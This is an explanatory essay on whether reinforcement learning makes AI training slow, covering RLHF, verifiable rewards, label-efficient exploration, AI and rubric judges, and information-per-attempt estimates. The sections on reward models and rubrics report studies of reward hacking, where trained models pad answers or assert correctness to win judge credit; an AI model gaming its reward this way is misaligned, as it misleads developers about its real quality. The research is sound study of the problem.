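# Does slow RLHF training hold back the leading AI labs, or will they switch to systems that learn faster?

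## What the argument claims and what "slow" means

Developers build large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad phases. During pretraining, a network learns to predict text, and during post-training it learns to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL) is a post-training method in which the model tries something, receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the version that made chat assistants popular, takes the score from a model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

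Some people argue that RL is such a slow and wasteful way to learn that it limits how fast AI capabilities can grow. The usual reply is that developers will switch to something faster. Both positions are hard to assess as usually stated, partly because "slow" covers several different problems and partly because the training has changed a lot since complaints about RLHF became common.

### How developers make a leading model

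Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour) to predict each next token. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, writes that models usually train on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and that labs gather 10 to 20 times as much data as they end up using. The result is a base model, which does little besides complete text. In Lambert's example, a base model given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was" completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona.

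Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Developers collect prompts with good answers attached, and the model learns to predict those answers. A post-trained model given the same opening words replies with a sentence about Bush's two terms and stops. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists several limits of SFT. Good demonstrations take time and money to produce, and the dataset stays fixed once people have written it. Qualities such as tone or creativity also have no single correct answer to copy, though most people can easily say which of two answers they like better.

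RL differs from the earlier stages in where its training data comes from. In pretraining and SFT, as *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) explains, the model fits a fixed, external set of text, while in RL it learns from text it has generated itself. Much of the alleged slowness comes from having to generate that text, one attempt after another, before the model can learn from it.

### One update of each kind

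For example, a model might get a prompt from Lambert's talk, "Explain the moon landing to a six-year-old," and write two answers. Answer A describes how the Apollo program culminated in a successful lunar landing. Answer B describes people who built a special rocket, walked around on the moon and came home safely. A human rater picks B.

That choice does not touch the language model directly. It trains the reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, r. The standard assumption, which comes from the Bradley-Terry-Luce model of paired comparisons, is that the chance of a rater preferring B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

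P(B preferred to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model starts by scoring both answers 0.5. The formula then gives B a 50% chance of being chosen, which is a poor prediction because the rater chose B. Training pushes the scores apart, and with B at 1.5 and A at 0.5 the chance rises to 73%. After many comparisons on many prompts, the reward model can estimate which answers people would choose, including answers no one has read.

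In the RL step itself no rater takes part. The language model receives a prompt and writes a fresh answer, and the reward model scores it. The training program then subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the model as it stood after SFT. In symbols, it seeks to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy from after SFT. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to answers, and β sets how much that difference costs. If the model in training gives its answer twice the probability that the frozen copy gives it, the penalty on that one sample is β × log 2. With β at 0.1 this comes to about 0.07, so an answer that scored 1.5 counts as 1.43. An update rule then makes answers with high totals more likely. (The usual one was proximal policy optimization,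 or PPO, which keeps each step small.) The penalty matters because the reward model is only an approximation of human taste, and as Liu and colleagues note, a model free to drift can exploit its weaknesses without getting any better.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the loop but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and the model makes eight attempts, each with some working and a final number. The program gives an attempt 1 if its final number is 408 and 0 otherwise. If two attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. GRPO is an update rule that compares attempts at the same prompt. A simple form of it subtracts the average from each score, so each right attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update makes the text of the two right attempts more likely and the text of the other six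 less likely.

Programming tasks work the same way on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, defines each task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. For a coding task, the model works in an isolated container that holds a software project. The checks include tests that failed before the model's changes and should now pass, and tests that already passed and should still pass. The model may issue many commands before any test produces a score.

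A hybrid method handles tasks without a checkable answer. A judge model marks a response against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and a formula combines the marks into one score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats rubrics as a third kind of reward, alongside human feedback and automatic checks, and warns that training with them depends heavily on the judge's quality.

### RLHF is now one part of RL training

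Complaints about RLHF predate this variety of rewards. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI that year, described it as a stopgap. The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM* reports his comparison with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself and counting wins. If DeepMind had used RLHF, people would have compared perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, a reward model would have learned their "vibe check", and the program would have learned to reach positions that look good. Karpathy objected more to what the score measures than to the speed of learning. He also explained that nobody had switched to real wins and losses because it is unclear what an objective reward would be for summarising an article or telling a joke.

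Developers have since moved to tasks that do have objective rewards. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls RLVR the dominant approach for building reasoning models and agents (models that carry out tasks with tools), and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that RLHF is used mainly for open-ended conversation. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and RLVR teaches judgment, as checked by a program. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with both an instruction-following and a reasoning version. Its developers chose RLVR because a program could check the answers to every prompt they had, so they didn't need a reward model, whose noise might swamp the learning signal.

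Developers still use human preferences in training. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the jobs of its paid crowd workers. Lambert describes RLHF as evolving far more slowly than the rest of post-training and as no longer the industry's main focus. There is little doubt about the direction of the shift, but its exact extent inside the leading American labs is uncertain, because most of the detailed evidence comes from developers who publish their recipes and those labs publish much less.

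The argument today therefore has to be about RL as a whole, because a proof that RLHF needs too many human labels would show little about a coding agent that learns from test results. The best-known recent version, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), discusses capabilities gained through RL "from verifiable rewards".

### Four meanings of "slow"

A training method can be slow because it needs many human labels for each improvement. This criticism applies to RLHF in particular. RLVR doesn't need a human label for each attempt, although somebody still has to build the tasks. DeepSeek has begun to train its model to build them too, rewarding it for tasks that are difficult and free of errors.

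It can also be slow in the sense that each improvement takes a lot of computation, which is what Ord means. This is a matter of compute efficiency, or how much a learner improves per unit of computation. Sample efficiency is how much it improves per example or experience, and it can rise while compute efficiency falls. For example, a method that studied every attempt for longer might learn more from each one but need more computation for the same improvement.

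"Slow" can also refer to the clock time each attempt takes. Lambert cites an RL run for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion weights, that took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, or roughly 150,000 processor-hours. In principle, twice as many processors could finish the same run in half the days with the same total computation. But extra processors don't shorten a single attempt in which the model has to start a test suite, wait for it, read the output and try again. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the long tail of slow attempts as a persistent major bottleneck for training efficiency.

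Finally, people call these models slow learners because their weights do not change after release, although they can adapt to information in the current session (in-context learning). Claude Opus 5, for example, has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026. Developers can still train a later version on experience from use that they decide is worth teaching. DeepSeek collects failures and negative feedback that its employees submit, turns them into new training environments, and runs RL on those.

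Fixing one of these problems can leave the others unsolved or make them worse. The move from RLHF to RLVR removed the human rater, but it also took RL from single chat answers to long sessions with software tools. DeepSeek now allows up to a million tokens of context in these sessions, and each attempt takes far more time and computation than a single chat answer. A model that updated its own weights in use would address the lack of learning after release, but it might need at least as much time and computation per improvement as today's training.

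### Training method and architecture

The reply that developers will "switch to systems that learn faster" conflates changing the architecture with changing the training method. The architecture is the structure of the network, and nearly all leading language models use variants of the transformer, a design from 2017. The training method is the objective, the data and the update rule. Developers can change either one without changing the other.

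*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a model with a new architecture and an old training method. DeepSeek split the network into two halves so that it uses 8 billion parameters per token when reading and 16 billion when writing, and cut the memory it needs for each token of context to about a quarter of its predecessor's. DeepSeek did not change its post-training algorithms. It ran SFT, then RL, then on-policy distillation, in which a model trains on its own attempts while a teacher model scores every token. DeepSeek credits essentially all of its post-training gains to better and more varied tasks and environments. Debates about "replacing RL" tend to overlook improvements that come from better training data under an unchanged update rule.

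The move from RLHF to RLVR, by contrast, changed the source of reward but kept the transformer. Such a change is usually cheaper to try than a new architecture, because developers can test a new reward or update rule on a base model they already have. A new architecture generally requires pretraining again, which took 45 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Architecture can still affect the cost of RL. RL attempts involve the same processing and generation of text that users pay for, so an architecture that makes long sessions cheaper should also make RL attempts cheaper, even if the model learns no more from each one.

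### The premises and the reply

With those distinctions in hand, the argument comes to this:

1. RL is the main source of current capability gains.
2. RL is slow, above all in the computation it needs for each further gain.
3. No faster substitute will arrive soon.
4. So capabilities will grow more slowly than their recent pace suggests.

Ord supports the premise that RL drives current gains with a short history in another essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. OpenAI scaled up pretraining by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. It scaled up by another factor of ten for GPT-4.5, then quietly retired that model, while effort across the industry moved to RL on top of existing base models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* makes the stronger claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains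 came from post-training and RL computation alone.

This supports the premise for one company over one period. The same analysts add that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, so better pretraining can again improve its models. DeepSeek's figures also suggest that pretraining still brings gains. Its V4.1-Flash base model, before any RL, roughly matches the earlier V4-Pro base model in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a third of the parameters. Lambert's view of post-training is another reason not to give RL all the credit. In that view, the base model sets the ceiling and post-training has mostly been a way of reaching it, though Lambert considers it an open question whether large-scale RL goes further and teaches new abilities. If pretraining is still improving, slow RL limits only one of several sources of growth.

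The central claim about slowness is Ord's estimate that RL training needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of use. Ord's own conclusion is narrower than the fourth premise above. Ord expects further gains from the RL approach to come mostly from letting models reason at greater length, which raises the cost of every answer but need not stop progress.

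The reply disputes the premise that no substitute will arrive soon. Slow training costs developers a great deal of money, so they have a strong incentive to look for something better, and they have changed methods before. But the reply also assumes, usually without argument, that a better method exists and that researchers can find it within the period in question. The incentive to search does not establish either assumption.

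Readers of Ord's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over this gap. One commenter asked whether RL's inefficiency is like fusion power, where the obstacles are physical, or like the Manhattan Project, where physicists already knew the principle and money and parallel effort solved the remaining problems. The commenter leaned toward the Manhattan Project, and cited direct preference optimization (DPO) as a sign that developers quickly replace expensive methods. DPO trains on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

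Another commenter doubted that such analogies predict anything, because some scientific problems are easier than some engineering problems. Finding a new exoplanet, for example, is easier than settling Mars. The commenter added that many technologies still do not exist despite large incentives to develop them. Someone could also have made RL vastly more efficient seven years ago, and the commenter saw no reason to expect it now except a wish to see the trend continue. The first commenter gave up the analogy but still argued that labs hide their advances in RL, and that RL for new capabilities may scale differently from the RLHF that outsiders know best. The sceptic answered that automatic checks and learned reward models had been around for some three years, so any gains from them should already show in the record.

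The sceptic has the stronger argument on method. The size of the incentive can't be used to predict when a switch will happen, and the DPO example is weaker than it looks. By Lambert's estimate, DPO reaches 80% or more of the final performance at much lower cost, but it made learning from preferences cheaper, and the argument is now about RL on checked tasks. Still, the question of whether faster learning needs engineering or discovery is more useful when asked separately for each kind of slowness. DeepSeek addressed its long tail of slow attempts by starting new attempts while old ones were still running, and reports a substantial gain in efficiency. That was engineering and needed no new theory of learning, though learning much more from each attempt may well require one.

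The first commenter also proposed a test. If models trained with RL kept improving substantially over the following 18 to 24 months, that would suggest efficiency gains that outsiders could not see. But capabilities can also rise because developers use more computation on the same method, so telling the two apart would require knowing how much computation each gain took.

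## How much human feedback training needs

RLHF uses preference labels, each recording one person's choice between two answers to the same prompt. Developers can reduce the number of human labels they need by using each one more efficiently or by having an AI model judge the answers instead. Recent work suggests that both methods can greatly reduce this number, though most of the evidence comes from experiments without human raters.

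### What labels cost

In *Lecture 7* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10. At those prices, 200,000 labels would cost roughly $200,000 to $2 million, which a leading lab can easily afford.

Delays are harder to solve with money. According to Lambert's book on RLHF, the outside vendors that supply labels have too few raters to meet demand, and they favour large or famous customers. The developer and vendor have to agree on long instructions that cover corner cases, and the developer has to book raters for mathematics and programming weeks ahead. A small contract, worth about $500,000, then runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The developer throws out much of the early data while the two sides work out what good labels look like, and hopes to see the model improve by week four or five. If the training team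 isn't ready by then, the contract keeps running, and raters spend the last weeks comparing answers from a model the team doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used in a final model.

The model also picks up its raters' habits. Raters give too much weight to the opening words of an answer and tend to favour length and flattery.

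### How a reward model stretches the labels

RLHF is affordable because the reward model can score answers that no rater has read. The σ formula given earlier, usually called the Bradley-Terry formula, turns the gap between two scores into the chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer. A gap of 1 gives a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices more probable, with larger adjustments for more surprising choices. The adjustment to the gap between two answers' scores is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the reward model gave to the chosen answer. If it gave B 95% and the rater picks B, that figure is 0.05. If it gave B 50%, the figure is 0.5, so the adjustment is ten times as large. A rater's time costs the same in both cases, so a developer who picks pairs at random pays for many labels that mostly confirm what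 the reward model already predicts.

Once the reward model is trained, a developer can score millions of new answers just by running it, but the scores are only trustworthy for answers that resemble the ones people compared. Lambert's *Lecture 8* adds that the reward model has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else into a single number, which RL then optimises hard.

### Why labels on old answers lose value

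In offline RLHF, developers collect all the labels before training, using answers from one fixed model. In online RLHF, the language model writes new answers as it improves, raters compare them, and developers update both the reward model and the language model as the labels arrive. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) describes most existing implementations as offline and argues that this wastes expensive feedback.

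Labels become less useful as the model's answers grow less like the ones raters compared. Suppose the starting model often gets facts wrong. Raters pick the accurate answer in most pairs, and the reward model learns to score accuracy. After some training, nearly every answer is accurate, and the remaining differences are in clarity or judgment, which the old labels contain little information about. The reward model is also now scoring text unlike anything raters saw, so it is more likely to make mistakes, just as the language model is learning to get high scores from it. Lambert's book therefore recommends collecting labels on answers from the current family of models. Meta's Llama 2 team collected its labels in 14 stages.

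Fresh answers don't guarantee useful comparisons, though. Li and Yan prove that an existing online algorithm can get stuck even in a toy problem with one good answer and two bad ones. The algorithm samples answers whose value relative to the good one is uncertain, so it has the rater compare the two bad ones with each other. That doesn't show how either compares with the good answer, so the uncertainty remains and the algorithm keeps requesting the same comparison. With a maximum reward of 1 and a drift penalty β of 0.1, they prove there is at least a 16% chance that this continues for about 11,000 rounds. Comparing every new answer with one from the original model can fail too, because a much better answer wins nearly every time, so the result adds little information. Li and Yan instead pair an answer from the latest version of the model with one from the version before it. Their proofs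 cover a simplified setting without prompts, so they explain how labels are wasted but can't predict how many this method would save with a real language model.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Researchers had reported that choosing comparisons well reduced the human feedback needed by a factor of two to five. In March 2026, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported a much larger reduction. The team started from a version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, with 9 billion weights that had been through pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They used 200,000 training prompts on topics such as writing, coding, summarising, mathematics and science.

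The experiment used a reward model in place of human raters. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than the one in training, and the team had trained it on real human choices. For each pair of answers, the reward model scored both, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into the probability of preferring each answer, and picked one at random according to those probabilities. Choices came in batches of 64.

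The team compared four algorithms. Offline RLHF generated every answer with the starting model, fitted a reward model to all the labels, and trained the language model against it. Periodic RLHF generated new answers with the latest model after every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, and retrained both models from their starting points on all the data collected so far. Shorter periods improve the result, but the more frequent retraining soon requires a lot of compute.

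Online RLHF avoided the retraining by updating both networks after every batch. The language model wrote sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts, and the simulated rater compared two answers to each prompt, picked at random. The language model then trained on that pair and on the answers with the highest and lowest reward scores. Next, it wrote sixteen answers to each of 64 more prompts and trained on pairs the reward model chose, without the rater. For each batch of 64 labels, the language model wrote 2,048 answers to 128 prompts and trained on at most four answers to each prompt.

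Models trained with earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse or slow the learning down, but both hurt performance. The team found a simpler remedy, which they call an affirmative nudge, that prevented the collapse without slowing learning. The training signal for an answer is the reward model's estimate of the chance that it beats the other answer in its pair, minus one half. If that chance is 70%, the better answer gets +0.20 and the worse one −0.20. The nudge adds a small positive constant to both. With a constant of 0.05, the signals would become +0.25 and −0.15, so the update reinforces the better answer slightly more than it discourages the worse one.

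The fourth algorithm, information-directed exploration, used the same online training but chose which two of the sixteen answers to send to the rater. To measure the reward model's uncertainty, the team attached 100 small networks to it, each of which scored answers using the same underlying features. These networks and the other new components added less than 5% to the number of weights. For every possible pair of answers, the program computed 100 predictions of the rater's choice, then sent the rater the pair on which the predictions differed most.

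Disagreement between the predictions is a better guide to which pairs need a label than a 50% forecast. If three of the networks give 10%, 50% and 90%, a label will show which is wrong. If all three give 50%, they already predict a toss-up, and a label will teach them little. In one of the team's examples, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The networks disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most about "positive" and "Neutral."

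### The measured gain and the projected one

The team measured success by the trained model's win rate against the starting model. This was the average probability, as estimated by the simulated rater, of choosing the trained model's answer over the starting model's on 1,000 prompts held back from training. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000, a measured gain of more than ten times.

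The paper's abstract also gives a figure of 1,000 times, which is an extrapolation. The team fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n / a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. The paper extends the curves to project that exploration with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. Nobody has run either experiment, and 1 billion labels is 5,000 times as many as the paper's experiments used.

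The projection is also very sensitive to b. If 20,000 labels with exploration match 200,000 with offline training, then b has to be about 2.2 times as large for exploration for 1 million labels to match 1 billion. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would still be large, but about 230 times rather than 1,000. A small error in fitting the curves is enough to remove most of the projected gain, so the measured tenfold gain is much better evidence.

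Even the measured gain may not carry over fully to human raters. The simulated rater made its choices by the Bradley-Terry formula, which the reward models also assume, so an assumption that holds only approximately for people held exactly in the experiment. Lambert's *Lecture 8* points out that human preferences drift during labelling, depend on the question's framing, and can be circular. The same simulator also supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the language model could have raised its win rate by learning to exploit the simulator's quirks.

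The team tested one modest-sized model, and its win rate over its own starting point doesn't show whether it can do anything new. They also say they left out details other researchers would need to reproduce the work.

The comparison with offline RLHF probably also overstates the method's advantage, because developers who collect labels in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2, are already closer to the periodic version. To gain more, they would need raters who can return labels in batches of 64, or about 300 batches for 20,000 labels, and the weekly deliveries in Lambert's example are far too slow for that. A company with a popular chatbot could perhaps get quick comparisons from its users instead.

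Smaller studies support the general idea that the choice of comparison matters. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), earlier work by the DeepMind group, had already reached high performance with far fewer queries by using uncertainty to choose them, though only the reward model learned. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated 100 items with hidden quality scores and no language model. Its pairing rule produced a ranking from fewer than 2,500 comparisons, and random pairing needed more than 17,500 to beat it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tried uncertainty-guided choices on a language model with only 70 million weights. With 1,400 labels from another stand-in for human raters, the reward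 model's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%, a much less dramatic improvement than DeepMind's.

All of these results measure efficiency by the number of labels used. DeepMind's online algorithm generates sixteen answers for each label, and its tenfold gain doesn't show that training used any less computation. Better label efficiency therefore addresses the complaint that RLHF needs too much human feedback, but not Ord's complaint about computation.

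### AI models as raters

DeepMind's simulated rater was a research tool, but developers also use AI judgments to train real products. Lambert's *Lecture 7* puts the price of one AI preference below $0.01, at least 100 times less than a human one. That saving is larger than the gain DeepMind measured, and developers don't have to wait for a vendor. Models became reliable enough to give this feedback at around the level of GPT-4, and Lambert says AI feedback has since become the default.

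AI-generated data has not replaced human data everywhere. Lambert's book reports that AI-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in supervised fine-tuning, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. The evidence on preference labels is mixed. Academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well as human ones, yet leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Later studies, summarised in *Lecture 7*, got the best results by sending hard cases to people and most of the rest to an AI model. No one has worked out the right balance across all kinds of task, and the labs don't publish theirs.

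Lambert gives a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the problem as a formula:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging 10,000 labels shrinks random noise by a factor of 100, because errors in different directions cancel out, but it doesn't shrink a bias that every label shares. If an AI judge scores longer answers higher, a million more labels from it will teach the model even more firmly to write long answers. AI judges also tend to favour their own text, answers that agree with the user, and answers that claim to be correct. In the formula, reward hacking is when training raises a model's score by exploiting the bias instead of improving the answers.

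### Written scoring guides

Developers can limit a judge's freedom by writing down what it should look for. The approach goes back to Anthropic's 2022 Constitutional AI method, in which a model judges answers against a fixed list of principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) traces the move from such general lists to rubrics tailored to each prompt.

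For example, a rubric for a parent's question about a child's fever might assign 5 points for explaining when to seek emergency care, 3 for recommending fluids, and −2 for suggesting aspirin. A judge model checks whether each item applies. Under a common scoring rule, an answer earns the points for each good item it contains and, without the minus sign, for each bad item it avoids. The program then divides the sum by the maximum possible. An answer that covers emergency care, omits fluids and doesn't suggest aspirin scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

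With rubrics, people write criteria once per prompt instead of judging every answer. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test built on 5,000 medical conversations. Developers can now automate part of this work by having a model draft rubrics from reference answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that sells training data, found that the savings come with two kinds of error (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-weight model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. A panel of three leading models then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. At each checkpoint, the team looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to receive credit. With the weak judge, all three panel models rejected 39% of the new credits in medicine early on and 65% by the end. Often a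 criterion asked for two things and the judge gave credit for one. The strong judge kept the figure between 15% and 21% but costs considerably more to run.

A better judge doesn't help when the rubric leaves something out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for accuracy and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the points in the rubrics the team examined rewarded an answer for containing something. Listing what a good answer should include is far easier than listing all the ways it might mislead, and a model can collect most of the points by writing more. The team ran each setup only once and did not show that the rubrics' structure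 caused the decline, though that explanation fits the pattern well.

Models can also learn to persuade a judge to give them higher scores. *OPD Before RL* (2026) rescored 4,096 answers from a model trained on rubrics, after telling the judge to give no credit for mere claims of correctness and to quote evidence for each content criterion it marked as met. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Stricter scoring in general may explain some of the drop, but the result shows how much a training score can depend on the judge's instructions.

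*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a partial remedy that takes little extra compute. Each training step leaves out a random part of the rubric, so the model can't learn to satisfy only the same few criteria. Leaving out 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on a hard version of HealthBench and up to 7% on a test of research questions.

Developers can only tell whether such remedies work by checking them against a better judge, which eventually means people. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts, and found that it agreed with them about as well as experts agree with each other. Checking a judge this way takes far fewer human decisions than labelling a whole training set, but each decision requires an expert, and developers have to repeat the check as models move on to harder questions.

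## How much a model learns from each attempt

Automatic checks make attempts easy to score, but a typical check gives only a pass or fail, and by then the model may have written tens of thousands of tokens. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Ord argues that RL therefore gives a model far less to learn from than pretraining does for the same amount of computation.

### Ord's estimate

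Ord measures information in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit when both answers are equally likely, and picking one of N equally likely options takes log2 N bits. GPT-3 had about 50,000 possible tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, so seeing the next token gives a model at most about 16 bits. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the next token gives it about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that seeing it gives about 3 bits.

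As a check, Ord assumes that GPT-4 has about 10^12 weights and was trained on about 10^13 tokens of text. At about 30 bits per weight, that is 3 bits of storage per token. Ord is surprised that this matches the earlier estimate so closely, and suspects that inefficient learning and inefficient storage roughly cancel out.

Ord bases the estimate for RL on DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 reasoning model. Its first version used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, and a later version used about 23,000. An attempt of 10,000 tokens that ends in a pass or a fail gives at most 1 bit of information, or 0.0001 bits per token. Attempts at longer tasks give even less per token. METR, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. Ord guesses that a model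 would write about 1 million tokens in such an attempt, which gives at most 0.000001 bits per token.

Pretraining's 3 bits are 30,000 times the figure for the shorter attempts and 3 million times the figure for the longer ones. Ord rounds the second ratio to about a million. These ratios assume that a token takes about the same amount of computation in both kinds of training, which is accurate enough for an estimate this rough.

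*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, proves roughly the same limit. The update from one attempt is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction is the change to the weights that would make the attempt's text more likely, which the training program can compute without knowing the score. The number is how far the score is above or below average. Only this number depends on what the task rewards, so the update can't contain more information about the reward than the number does, however large the model is.

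The proof covers policy-gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO. A method that also trained the model to predict what its environment will do next, such as what a test will print, could learn more from the same attempt. Methods that score every token could also learn more.

### Bits per attempt

A related argument splits the comparison into two factors:

bits per unit of compute = samples per unit of compute × bits per sample

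A sample is one token in pretraining and one attempt at a task in RL. Ord's figures mostly concern samples per unit of compute, because an attempt takes thousands or millions of tokens. The number of bits the model learns from each attempt depends on the pass rate p, the chance that the attempt succeeds.

An event with probability p carries −log2 p bits when it happens, so rare events carry more. An attempt passes with probability p and gives −log2 p bits, or fails with probability 1 − p and gives −log2(1 − p) bits. The average is the entropy of the result:

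H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

When the chance of passing, p, is 0.5, a pass and a failure each carry 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit per attempt. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens once in 100 attempts, so it adds 0.066 bits to the average. A failure happens 99 times in 100 but carries only 0.0145 bits, so it adds 0.014. The average is about 0.08 bits per attempt.

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | Tokens per bit, at 10,000 tokens an attempt |
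|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | about 124,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | about 880,000 |

Supervised training on worked answers is most informative when the model is far from being able to do the task, which is when RL supplies almost no information. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, showing it that answer supplies about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much as the average pass-or-fail result. A better base model makes RL more informative by raising the pass rate, so the two stages partly complement each other.

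The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model already passes 99% of the time also gives only 0.08 bits per attempt. Ord notes that this could be a problem for developers trying to reach the very high reliability that many practical uses require.

### Why developers choose tasks of middling difficulty

With the usual update rules, a model learns even less from hard tasks than the entropy formula suggests. In GRPO, if all eight attempts at a prompt fail or all eight pass, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the prompt. This happens to 92% of groups when the pass rate is 1%, but to fewer than 1% when it is 50%.

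*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a learning speed proportional to [p(1 − p)]^(3/2) for an idealised version of GRPO. This speed peaks at p = 0.5 and is about 127 times lower at p = 0.01. Experiments show the same general pattern. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in eight attempts and trained two small models on each group separately. Medium problems produced the largest gains, easy ones smaller but steady gains, and hard ones the smallest.

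Models can still learn from hard tasks. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) re-examined prompts that earlier work had labelled unlearnable and found that performance on them does improve, at about a third of the normal rate. The labels were unstable because a few attempts can't distinguish a 1% pass rate from a 5% one.

A model can also get better at a hard task by practising easier ones. In *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a model's pass rate on software tasks it never saw in training rose from 44% to 77%, as much as it rose on the tasks it trained on. Counting only the bits a model gets from attempting a task leaves out what it learns from other tasks.

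Tasks of middling difficulty become easier as the model improves. One that it solves half the time today may be nearly useless for training after a few hundred updates, so developers need a steady supply of harder tasks.

### Whether low information explains slow scaling

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord linked RL's low information to an estimate that capabilities rise slowly as developers add RL computation. A commenter objected that a constant penalty can't produce that result. Suppose that capability rises by the same amount, a, with every tenfold increase in computation C, and that RL gets one ten-thousandth as much from each unit of computation:

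a × log10(C / 10,000) = a × log10(C) − 4a

The penalty lowers the whole curve by 4a, but the next tenfold increase in computation still adds a. RL would therefore start far behind pretraining and then improve just as fast. Its slope would be shallower only if the information per unit of computation kept falling during training.

Ord agreed that the explanation didn't have quite the right shape, and said the connection in the essay was meant to be qualitative. Ord then suggested longer attempts as part of the answer. During DeepSeek-R1's training, the average attempt grew roughly linearly from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total computation grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the computation allows only 10 times as many steps. If capability depends on the logarithm of the number of steps, this alone halves the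 slope.

That accounts for some of the slowness Ord estimated, but not all of it. The commenter expected RL's slope to be 1.5 to 2 times shallower than pretraining's, compared with the 3 times implied by Ord's estimate, and suggested that developers could recover some of the loss by controlling the length of attempts and improving the data. The objection succeeds against the simple version of the argument, because a ratio of 10,000 or a million describes how inefficient RL is at a given moment. Whether RL holds back future growth depends more on how quickly attempts lengthen as models take on harder tasks.

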